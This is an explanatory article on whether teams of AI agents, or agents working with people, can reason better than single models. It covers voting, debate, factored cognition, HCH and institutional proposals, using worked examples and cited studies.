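# Collective reasoning among AI systems: whether consulting other AIs or people could produce new forms of thinking

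## What is collective reasoning among AI systems, and what would count as new thinking?

Collective reasoning among AI systems is reasoning in which two or more AI agents, or agents and people together, use one another's reasons, findings or answers. Examples range from three copies of a model voting on an exam question to the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work together on a famous mathematics problem in 2026. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, an October 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI. The article treats it as an open question whether such teams gain new abilities or only apply existing ones faster, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as new.

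### Models, agents and chains of thought

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between many simple processing units whenever the model makes a mistake. The resulting patterns, which developers do not write by hand, let the model translate, write code or answer questions. "Compute" is the computing power used to train or run a model.

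Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that looks dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube, while one that reasoned first checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against each clue and chose the beans. Longer chains of thought and extra agents both use more compute, so when compute is limited, developers often have to trade one for the other.

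An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents, which choose their own steps and tools, from workflows, in which programmers set the order of steps in advance. Groups can also work either way, with a programmer fixing who speaks when or the agents deciding among themselves.

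### Three things under one name

Suppose three agents have to find out why a factory's output fell in March.

The agents might pool their finished answers by majority vote. Each agent investigates alone and names a cause, and a simple program picks the most common one. No agent sees another's reasons, and the vote can't return a cause that no agent named.

The agents might exchange reasons. One agent blames a broken press, and another objects that the repair log shows the press was fixed in February. The first agent rechecks the records and finds that the press ran at half speed after the repair. The group ends with an explanation that no member began with.

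Or the agents might divide up the work, so that one reads the maintenance logs, another the order book and another the staff rosters, and someone combines the reports. The result can cover far more than one agent would have time to read, but somebody has to know beforehand how to divide the job.

Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*. They distinguish methods that compare or merge complete candidate solutions from methods that assign subtasks, and reserve the term "collaborative computation" for agents that challenge, repair and complete each other's partial reasoning. They think the first two approaches are powerful whenever people can specify the useful pieces in advance, and that joint reasoning is worthwhile when no member has a whole solution and nobody yet knows how to split the problem.

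The labels on actual systems don't reliably show which kind of method they use. In multi-agent debate, agents answer, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds. Although this looks like an exchange of reasons, Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues group it with methods that work on finished answers, because the debaters start from complete solutions and the debate may do little more than choose among them. Many systems also combine methods. For example, a team may split up a job, argue over one part of it and vote at the end. If the team does well, its success alone doesn't show which method was responsible.

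### Five standards for new thinking

When someone reports that a group of agents reasons better than one agent, the claim could mean any of the following, in rising order of ambition:

1. The group reaches the same answer sooner.
2. The group does better than its strongest member.
3. The group does better than its strongest member when both may use the same amount of compute.
4. The group is correct where no member working alone was correct.
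5. The group arrives at concepts or methods that neither its members nor people had.

Splitting a task among more workers usually finishes it sooner but uses more total labour. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher whose work is described in an Understanding AI article, borrows a "stepping on toes" parameter from economics to describe how well a task divides. At a value of 1, extra workers cause no waste, but real tasks usually fall between 0 and 1. A swarm of agents that runs AI experiments faster may bring forward a more capable model, which the article gives as a case of speed turning into capability. Even then, one agent could have done the swarm's work with more time.

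Standard 2 comes from the study of human groups. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) call it weak synergy when a group outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) apply strong synergy to AI teams, but they also count a team that only equals its best member. Weak synergy matters little to someone choosing an AI system, because they can usually find out which model is strongest and use that one alone.

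The problem with standard 2 is that a team nearly always uses more compute than a single agent. Four agents that each write four messages produce sixteen pieces of reasoning. With the same compute, the strongest agent could think for longer, or answer the question sixteen times and take a majority vote, which researchers call self-consistency. If it then matches the team, the team's gain came from the extra compute rather than from consulting other agents. A compute-matched comparison tests for this by giving both sides the same budget.

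### The routing oracle

Applying Standard 4 requires a way to tell whether a team produced a correct answer or only found one that a member already had. In an invented example, three agents, A, B and C, each try ten problems alone.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | | 5 |
| B | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | 4 |
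| C | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | 2 |
| Routing oracle | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | 8 |

The strongest member, A, scores 5. A routing oracle is an imaginary selector that always picks a correct member if there is one. Here it takes A's answers to problems 1 to 5, B's to 6 and 7, and C's to 8, for a score of 8. The name comes from routing, the practice of sending each question to the model that seems best suited to it. Pappu, El and colleagues call the same ceiling "at least one correct". No real system is guaranteed to reach it by selection, because perfect selection requires already knowing the right answers. A majority vote among A, B and C is guaranteed to get only problems 4, 5 and 7 right, fewer than A gets alone.

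Suppose the three agents talk and the team scores 7. It has beaten A by two problems and passed standard 2. But good selection could have produced all seven answers, so by this count the team has improved by selection at most. A team that scores 9 must have solved problem 9 or problem 10, both of which all three agents failed alone.

A total score can also obscure new thinking. A team that solves problems 9 and 10 but abandons correct answers to 1, 2 and 3 during discussion also scores 7, even though it has done something new. Anyone applying the oracle, as Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues do with real teams, learns more from the individual problems than from the total.

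The idea is seventy years old. In the 1950s psychologists often cited an earlier study by Shaw, in which groups of four did better than individuals on puzzles such as ferrying three jealous husbands and their wives across a river. Shaw credited the interaction within the groups. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how well the groups would have done if interaction had contributed nothing. Their Model A has a group succeed whenever at least one member could have solved the puzzle alone. If each person has probability *p* of solving it, a group of *k* people succeeds with probability

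1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If *p* is 15 per cent and the group has four people, that comes to 48 per cent. The group looks more than three times as able as an individual, even though its members have learned nothing from each other.

Psychologists later called this pattern "truth wins". It rests on the assumption that the others will recognise a correct solution once a member proposes it. *The more the merrier?* (2018), a study of group size and decisions, links that assumption to demonstrability, meaning how easily people can tell correct from incorrect reasoning once someone has stated it. When demonstrability is low, a member may have the right answer and still fail to persuade the group. Lorge and Solomon knew that an "unable majority" might block an able minority, but they did not expect this in Shaw's groups and left it out of their test.

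Their second model is even more relevant to new thinking. Shaw's groups had done somewhat better than Model A predicted, so Lorge and Solomon supposed that a puzzle has two stages. In the river puzzle, where the boat holds three, the first stage is to see that it should carry only a husband and his own wife. After that the crossings are repetitive. Suppose 15 per cent of people can manage both stages, 15 per cent only the first, 15 per cent only the second, and the rest neither. A group of four can succeed even if no member can manage both stages, as long as one can manage the first and another the second. This raises the group's chance of success from 48 to 61 per cent.

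Such a group would beat the routing oracle on some puzzles, even though some member could already do each step of its solution. Passing standard 4 therefore shows that a group produced an answer no member had, but not whether it reasoned in a way that was new to any of them.

Language models bring a further complication, since they answer partly by chance. The same model can fail a problem on one try and solve it on the next, so the ticks in the table above would shift if the agents sat the test again. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, separates two quantities that the usual oracle runs together. If three models have chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ of solving a problem, a router that must commit to one of them can expect at best the largest of the three. Calling all of them and keeping any correct answer succeeds with probability

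1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃),

which is Lorge and Solomon's Model A with unequal members. For two models that each succeed half the time, the figures are 50 and 75 per cent. The second needs more calls as well as an answer key.

This matters for any claim that a team has met standard 4. Say agent A can solve problem 9 one time in ten. A test that gives A one solo try will most likely mark the problem as beyond A, but in ten tries A would get at least one correct answer about 65 per cent of the time. A team discussion gives A several attempts, so the team may find an answer that A could have found alone with more tries. A sound test therefore gives each member many solo tries. Chen asks researchers to report any gap to the oracle together with the pool of models, the procedure, the number of samples and the limit on answer length. The order of the five standards is also only rough, because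 a team can pass standard 4 against members who had one try each and still fail the compute-matched comparison in standard 3.

### Concepts that nobody had

Someone can mark the answers for the first four standards. The examiner has the solution to a competition problem, for example. Standard 5 is difficult mainly because no answer key can include a concept that nobody has had.

*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) uses a distinction from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, that helps define what counts as new thinking. Exploratory creativity produces something surprising within the existing rules of a field. The paper's example is move 37 by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which was a legal move in a very old game. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as relativity and non-Euclidean geometry did. A smaller change,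 such as a new method of proof, would also meet Standard 5, but a team that solved an unsolved problem by chaining together steps from different textbooks would not.

To apply the standard, somebody must first establish that an idea is new by comparing it with everything people have written, including the same idea in other words. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, found that automatic checks strict enough to reject much old work also tend to reject ideas that human researchers later carried out. Because few proposals are entirely new, they recommend judging the novelty of each claim separately.

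A new idea may also be worthless. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, distinguishes novelty as judges rate it from novelty that holds up when the idea is put into practice. Only expensive follow-up research can show whether an idea with the first kind also has the second. The survey adds that a thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature but follow only a handful of templates. This problem is especially relevant to large groups of agents, and detecting it requires comparing the ideas with each other as well as scoring them individually.

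It can also be unclear whether a result depended on using many agents. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve a problem about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent reasoning at the company, said afterwards that there was no evidence that so many agents were needed, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not run the comparison because it costs too much. New concepts are most likely to be found in discoveries of this size, but a proper control is also hardest to afford for them.

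*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls testing for transformational creativity "an open, and potentially unsolvable, problem". It also argues that agents cannot achieve such creativity because a probabilistic model of human language stays within human limits. But a model of human language can produce sentences that no human has written, and the mathematicians who invented non-Euclidean geometry had also learned their subject from other people's words. If nobody knows how to test for transformational creativity, a confident claim that agents lack it is as hard to support as a claim that they have it.

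## Who proposes that AI systems should reason with others, and why?

People who expect groups of AI systems to produce concepts that nobody has had mostly argue from precedent, because no one knows how to test for such concepts. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue from human history in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science* in March. They expect the next leap in intelligence to come from mixed societies of people and AI agents, and they reject the familiar picture of one machine mind that improves itself until it surpasses everybody.

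### The argument from history

Evans and colleagues argue that each earlier leap in intelligence joined minds together in a new way and left the individual brain much as it was. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored it in institutions that outlasted their staff. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, and Evans and colleagues conclude that the accounting system was in practice more intelligent than he was. Language models learn from the written record of this activity. The researchers reason that if intelligence has always been social, developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves.

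Noam Brown of OpenAI gave a shorter version in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from June 2025. He pointed out that cavemen had the same anatomy as people today but built no semiconductors or nuclear reactors. He attributed the difference to thousands of years in which billions of people cooperated and competed, and called current AIs "kind of like the cavemen of AI".

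The early part of this history is less certain than the later part. Evans and colleagues write that primate intelligence grew with social group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. However, in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Brown's comparison is harder to dispute because it holds anatomy constant. But populations, food surpluses and stocks of tools grew along with social organisation, and the historical record can't show how much each contributed.

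The inference from people to AI is even weaker. Cavemen could not give themselves bigger brains, so they had to improve in other ways, but AI developers can train a larger model or let it think for longer. No society in history had that choice, so we can't tell from history whether those options work better than reasoning with others.

A language model also differs from a caveman in that it starts out having read much of what civilisation wrote down. The models of 2025 mostly lacked a way to add to that knowledge from their own experience. In the same interview, Brown compared them to geniuses on their first day in a job, who spend ten minutes on one task and then another ten on an almost identical one. Better memory might fix that without a second agent.

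Toby Ord puts the "stepping on toes" value for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, between 0.5 and 0.7, according to Understanding AI, which is in line with economists' estimates for human teams. Agents seem to get in one another's way about as much as people do, so human organisations may be a fair guide to the inefficiencies of cooperation among AIs. The estimate doesn't show whether they are also a guide to what AIs can discover by cooperating. Testing that directly would require holding the models and the compute fixed and changing only the organisation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody has applied a century of research on teams to AI reasoning, and their own experimental evidence concerns single models whose chains of thought resemble arguments among several people.

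### Why arguing might help

The essay draws on the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011. They argued that people evolved to reason mainly to persuade others and to check what others tell them, rather than to find the truth alone. Hadfield, in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI researchers, illustrates the theory with a member of a foraging band who has skipped the berry picking. This person expects someone to ask where the berries are, and so comes up with an excuse. The excuse is probably poor, since most of the time nobody asks and a better one would be wasted effort. If the others do ask, they have good reason to look at it critically.

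People therefore find reasons for what they already think, but they spot faults in other people's reasons more easily than in their own. Someone thinking alone has no one to correct this bias, while members of a group who disagree can criticize each other's reasons. If the theory is right, groups should do much better than individuals on problems that most people get wrong alone.

Wason's selection task is such a problem. In a typical version, people see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose E and 4, but the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. In 1998 the psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that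 9 per cent of students working alone chose correctly, compared with 75 per cent of 20 groups of five or six.

Lorge and Solomon's first formula helps to show how much of that gain came from discussion. If 9 per cent of people can solve the task alone, a group of five or six will contain at least one solver only 38 to 43 per cent of the time. The groups did far better, which suggests that some of them reached, through discussion, an answer that no member had at the start. However, only 32 students worked alone, so the 9 per cent figure is rough. If the true rate were 20 per cent, about 70 per cent of groups would contain a solver and could succeed without any help from discussion.

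Other evidence casts doubt on how well people judge arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports on three experiments in which people's existing beliefs about a political topic influenced their verdict on an argument more than its quality did. People in similar studies did rate sound arguments above inconsistent ones and appeals to authority, but their prior beliefs predicted the ratings better than argument quality did. A defender of the theory could reply that rating an argument on a screen is not a discussion, because nobody answers back. Still, the theory looks safest for problems like the card task, where demonstrability is high and a doubter can quickly check the answer.

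Language models may not share this psychology. They did not evolve in foraging bands, and a model may well accept its own mistake when a copy of itself presents it. Before using Mercier and Sperber's reason to justify having AI systems argue, researchers would need to test whether a model catches more errors in another agent's reasoning than in its own.

### Courts, norms and newcomers

Human societies set rules for argument. A court, for example, fixes who may speak, what counts as evidence and who decides. Evans and colleagues want similar rules for AI agents, partly because they doubt that current training methods can control billions of them. In the most common method, which they liken to a parent correcting a child, people compare a model's answers and an algorithm adjusts the model towards the ones people prefer.

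Their alternative is "institutional alignment", which means defining roles and having agents fill them. They argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles no matter who fills them. They also propose having AI systems check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether a government AI's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. People would hold some of the roles.

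The essay assumes that it matters little which model fills each role, which is doubtful. Real courts choose judges for their training and give the two sides opposed interests. If the same model plays the prosecutor, the defender and the judge, all three may miss the same thing. An experimenter could test the assumption by keeping the roles and swapping the models. If the verdicts get much better or worse with each swap, the roles matter less than the essay supposes.

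Gillian Hadfield, who trained as an economist and taught law for decades, is also dissatisfied with training on individual preferences, but she worries more that norms change. Norms about mask wearing shifted repeatedly during the Covid pandemic, and a model that had learned one month's norms would have broken another's. She wants agents to have "normative competence", the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what it permits. Her example is a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because its training didn't cover vases. A person paid the same way walks around the vase because they imagine how the employer, a court or the neighbours would respond if it broke.

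Hadfield thinks agents could learn this by watching what a community punishes. Her group gives an agent a "normative module", which in its early form is just a prompt to pay attention to punishment, and places it in a community of language-model agents. The researchers check whether this newcomer is better than an agent without the module at identifying the authority the others follow. Some of the community's rules are deliberately silly, so the newcomer can't guess them using common sense. In other simulations the agents have an "altar", a source that has authority only because they all know the others consult it. Hadfield described these projects as work in progress and gave no results.

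On her account, reasoning has its own norms. Law students learn that an argument must fit earlier judgments or justify departing from them, and scientists learn which problems their field considers worth solving. An agent that consults a community would have to learn what the community accepts as a reason. This would help people follow the agent's contributions, but it might also discourage the agent from proposing anything outside the community's current rules, including new forms of thinking.

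A member of Hadfield's audience raised a different worry, that people now staff every institution, which limits how far institutions can drift from what people want, and that this limit may disappear if agents take over the work. Hadfield replied that aligning an agent with human institutions does not mean giving it a vote or a seat on a jury. She added that a society that lets agents run businesses may later decide to give them a say, and cited the free speech rights of American corporations as a case where such a decision arguably went wrong. Her reply addresses the worry only for agents that stay outside the institutions, whereas AI systems would hold some of the offices in the mixed courts and agencies that Evans and colleagues have in mind.

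### Humans consulting HCH

Evans and colleagues also imagine an agent that creates a small society to discuss a hard problem. The members of that society then create further societies for the parts they can't solve. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a stricter version of this arrangement in 2016. He wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude after far more thought than anyone has time for.

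His definition begins with a person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine. In effect Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called the arrangement HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", so the name contains itself just as the arrangement does. Written as a rule,

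HCH(*Q*) = Hugh's answer to *Q* after he has put any sub-questions he likes to HCH.

No one can build the ideal version, but a developer could approximate it with a model that imitates people. The developer would start by training the model on short tasks, because it is easy to record what a person does in ten minutes but nearly impossible to collect examples that span ten years. Many copies of the model would then work together on a longer task, and the developer would train the next model to imitate the whole group and repeat the process. The hope is that a system made of well-meaning ten-minute thinkers will remain well-meaning as it grows. Such a system can't be more capable than the model that does the predicting, and Christiano did not know whether it would be equally capable.

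Suppose, in an invented example, that Hugh has ten minutes to decide whether his town should replace its bus with minibuses that people book by phone. The bus carries 300 passengers a day at a cost of £5 each. He puts two questions to copies of himself, and they put questions to further copies:

- What would the minibuses cost per passenger?
  - How many passengers can one minibus carry in an hour? *Twelve.*
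  - What do a minibus and its driver cost per hour? *£48.*
- Who uses the bus?
  - What did the latest passenger survey find? *A third of passengers use wheelchairs or walking frames.*

The first copy divides 48 by 12 and reports £4. Hugh sees a saving of £300 a day and recommends the minibuses.

But passengers in wheelchairs take longer to board. If this cuts the number of passengers to eight an hour, the cost rises to £6 each and the town loses £300 a day. The copy who estimated twelve and the copy who read the survey never heard about each other's findings. Hugh could send the first question down again with the new information, but only if he notices the connection within his ten minutes.

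The main objection to HCH is that much of thinking consists of noticing such connections, so nobody can divide up a problem properly without already knowing which pieces belong together. Defenders can point to factories and markets, which split enormous jobs among people who understand little of the whole, and can add that HCH has unlimited workers and no internal rivalries. Sceptics reply that HCH has to split every problem it is given, including those that are hard to split, and that a single failure can spoil the final answer. They also worry that in a very large tree, some copy far down will eventually return a convincing but wrong argument, and each copy above it will have only minutes to catch the error.

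The hope of getting intelligence out of limited parts is older than HCH. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many simple processes, which he called agents. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on one called Add, which calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it down, though none of them understands what a tower is. Minsky's agents are far simpler than the parts of HCH, which are whole people, and they don't give one another reasons, whereas the parts of HCH communicate in ordinary language that an overseer can read.

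### Trials of factored cognition

The general method, called factored cognition, is to split a problem into parts that people can work on without knowing the whole. The first trials used human volunteers. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe a 2018 experiment in which 103 programmers took turns at mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 puzzles and solved four.

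The organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The relay used 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, so four solutions is a poor result. But 15 of the chains had no more than five players, the players were new to the format, and nobody ran a proper comparison with solo work. How the chains failed is more informative than the number of puzzles solved. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on a program and none of them fixed an error in a single line, because finding it required understanding both the puzzle and the code. One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read, but made good progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

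Ought (2020), a research organisation that specialised in factored cognition, tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, not the whole review. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

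| What the judges had | Accuracy over 49 claims |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% |
| The claim with smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

At the last of these levels, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the researchers chose the scoring thresholds after seeing the results. With other thresholds, accuracy fell back to 55 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not tell whether the extra layer of claims had helped.

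Some of the errors arose because short quotations can lose the meaning of a whole text. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations that called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, but no short quotation proved it. Another review made its approval clear over a full paragraph, though no single sentence praised the film. Other failures came from Ought's rules. Rebuttals had to be quotations, so the second expert couldn't point out that evidence was missing.

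EleutherAI's *Factored cognition*, an early trial with a language model, found that the model made more mistakes on more deeply nested problems, since every step had to be right for the final answer to be right. If each step is correct 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 steps is right only 36 per cent of the time. Today's agents make fewer errors per step and can read a ten-page document in seconds, so they should avoid much of what went wrong in the relay. They would still need a way to notice when two separate answers are relevant to each other, which Hugh failed to do.

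### One stronger model instead

On one view, most consultation is unnecessary because a single model that has all the information does not have to pass anything on. Brown argued along these lines in the interview in which he compared AIs to cavemen. Before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, engineers had built elaborate systems that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning. The new models reasoned by themselves, and the extra machinery often made their results worse. Brown expected many other hand-built structures, including routers, to be "washed away by scale" in the same way.

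Brown was leading OpenAI's multi-agent research at the time. He objected to procedures that people design by hand, which he considered the field's main mistake, but he still expected cooperation among AIs to take them far beyond what they could do then. By September 2026 he was more modest about what cooperation could do. In the podcast interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he described a team of agents as a less efficient way to think than a single agent, because no member has all the context. The advantage of a team is speed, since people don't want to wait three years for an answer. He credited the use of many agents with less than a tenth of OpenAI's result on fluid flow.

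If the rival view is right, a team's advantage over one agent with the same compute should shrink as models improve, just as the advantage of the systems around GPT-4o did. But better reasoning is only one reason to consult others. Even a very strong model can't work out by reasoning alone what a town's passenger survey found, so it has to ask somebody who has read it. A stronger model also can't serve as an independent check on itself, and independent checks are a large part of what Evans and colleagues want their institutions to provide.

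## How do AI agents ask for, exchange and combine reasoning?

An agent that lacks a fact or needs an independent check on its work has to decide whether to consult another AI or a person. Consulting takes time and compute, and the adviser may be wrong. The general rule is to ask when the expected reduction in error justifies the time and compute.

Suppose an agent answers 70 per cent of questions correctly and an adviser 80 per cent. Each error costs £100 and each consultation £5. Working alone, the agent loses an average of £30 per question. If it always takes the adviser's answer, it loses £20 through errors and pays £5 for the advice, so asking gains £10 for £5. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, *a* the adviser's, *L* the cost of an error and *c* the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

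(*a* − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

At these prices, asking stops being worthwhile once the agent's own chance of being right passes 75 per cent.

### When to ask, and whom

An agent can do much better if it knows which questions it is likely to get wrong. Say it is right 95 per cent of the time on the easy half of its questions and 45 per cent on the hard half, which still averages 70 per cent, while the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time on both. The agent loses an average of £30 per question if it never asks, £25 if it always asks and £15 if it asks only about the hard half, so asking selectively saves it three times as much as always asking.

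Work from 2025 suggests that models were poor at detecting when they needed help. Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued that ordinary training and testing teach models to guess rather than admit uncertainty. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. They also give no credit for reporting a gap in knowledge that someone else could fill.

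Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta gave 20 models questions that had no good answer as posed, for example because a necessary detail was missing. Extra training in reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining to answer. Asking for help is different from declining, but both depend on noticing that something is missing.

An agent that simply copies its adviser's answer should ask the most accurate adviser. But an agent that reads the adviser's reasons may be able to tell which of them is right, so it also matters whether they make different mistakes. If the agent alone is right 70 per cent of the time, the adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, an agent that always recognised the better argument would match the routing oracle at 94 per cent. With an adviser who was right only 60 per cent of the time, and whose errors were also independent,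 it would reach 88 per cent. But an 80 per cent adviser who failed only on questions the agent also got wrong would limit it to 80 per cent. A weaker adviser who makes different mistakes can therefore be the better choice, provided the agent can judge the reasons it is given.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine several agents is a majority vote. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this helps. If three agents are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

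*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

When agents choose independently between two possible answers and each is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time with three agents and 92 per cent with eleven. If each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2 per cent with three agents and 25 per cent with eleven.

When there are more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a version of the theorem for *N* agents with the same beliefs who choose among *K* options. The correct answer only has to be more likely than its nearest rival. If the gap between their probabilities is Δ and *N* is larger than *K*/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

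1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

With four options and a gap of ten percentage points, this guarantee applies only when there are more than 400 agents, although far fewer would usually be enough. As *N* grows, even a small lead makes an answer almost certain to win, whether it is correct or wrong.

Independence is the condition that real agents are most likely to violate. Suppose that on half the questions, all three agents are right or wrong together. The vote is then right 70 per cent of the time on that half and 78.4 per cent on the rest, averaging 74.2 per cent. Adding more agents of the same kind cannot raise the average above 85 per cent, because they would all make the same mistakes on the shared half.

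Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without communicating. If a model always gets the same 70 questions out of 100 right and the other 30 wrong, every copy scores 70, and so does any vote among them. Voting helps on questions where the model's answers vary but the correct one is the most common.

### Correlated errors

One remedy might be to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests this by counting how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On one public leaderboard, models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong.

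Some of this overlap is easy to explain. Two Llama models from Meta agreed on 97 per cent of their shared failures, and one of them builds on the other. But Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87 per cent of their shared failures, which made up about 22 per cent of the questions. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a team from the best available models. Part of this pattern may come from the tests, because two good models that correctly answer a question with a faulty answer key will appear to share a mistake. Even so, adding a model from another company doesn't guarantee an independent answer.

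Comparing agents' beliefs to catch errors looks more promising for the intermediate steps of long tasks. *ExComm* (2026) examined four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, working in parallel on competition mathematics and on tasks that required web searches and file handling. Between 67 and 71.5 per cent of a copy's errors contradicted another copy's belief at the same step. Other copies shared only 5.6 per cent of the errors in mathematics and 13.6 per cent of those in the other tasks. For the remaining errors, no other copy had a relevant belief.

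These percentages cover every error that a copy made along the way, whereas the leaderboard figures cover only questions that both models got wrong. These percentages may also be too favourable, because AI critics identified the errors, and the count would omit any mistake that the agents and critics all shared.

### Multi-agent debate

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023. Unlike voting, it uses the agents' reasons. In each round, the agents look for errors or gaps in one another's answers. After the last round, a majority vote or a judge settles the final answer (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*).

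When every agent reads every other agent's answer, the amount of reading grows quickly with the number of agents. Five agents do 20 readings per round, or ten if they are arranged in a ring and each reads only its two neighbours' answers. Choi and colleagues call the first arrangement decentralised debate and the second sparse debate. They also tried a centralised version, in which one agent gathers the responses and writes an updated answer each round.

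Later designs gave the agents different roles. In one called Multi-Persona, an "angel" argues for an answer, a "devil" argues against it and a judge decides. Rather than use the same model for every role, Zhang and colleagues chose a model at random from a pool each time an agent responded. This improved all the debate methods they tried.

The order of speaking matters too. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (Zargari Marandi, 2026), three small models forecast how world events would affect inflation. In one format, they spoke in turn and could read only what others had said in the same round. In another, they could read only the previous round. A third format added a judge model that ranked the agents and kept the lowest-ranked one from speaking in the next round.

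The agents' forecasts converged most when the judge could silence one of them. Some of that agreement may have been automatic, because a silenced agent can no longer disagree. In every format, the agents' arguments shared more vocabulary than those of agents working alone. The study measured agreement and variety but not accuracy, so it doesn't show which format produces the most accurate forecasts.

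### Why a debate might not improve accuracy

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect little from a round of debate. They treat each agent's belief as a set of weights on the possible answers, much like coloured balls in an urn. An agent might start with seven red balls for the correct answer and three blue balls for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 70 per cent of the time. After reading the group's answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each answer.

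Suppose five agents start with identical urns, and each agent counts its own answer along with the other four. This is what can happen in one round:

| Correct answers in the group | Chance of this | Each agent's new chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.8% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 30.9% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 53.3% |
| 0 | 0.2% | 46.7% |

An agent is slightly more likely to improve than to get worse, but the possible losses are larger. Weighted by their chances, the results in the last column average exactly 70 per cent, which is where the agents began. The same thing happens with other numbers. If an urn holds *S* balls, a share *p* of them red, and the agent reads *n* answers that are each correct with probability *p*, it will add *np* red balls on average. The expected new share is

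(*Sp* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. It resembles a fair game, in which a player's expected winnings stay the same however many rounds they play.

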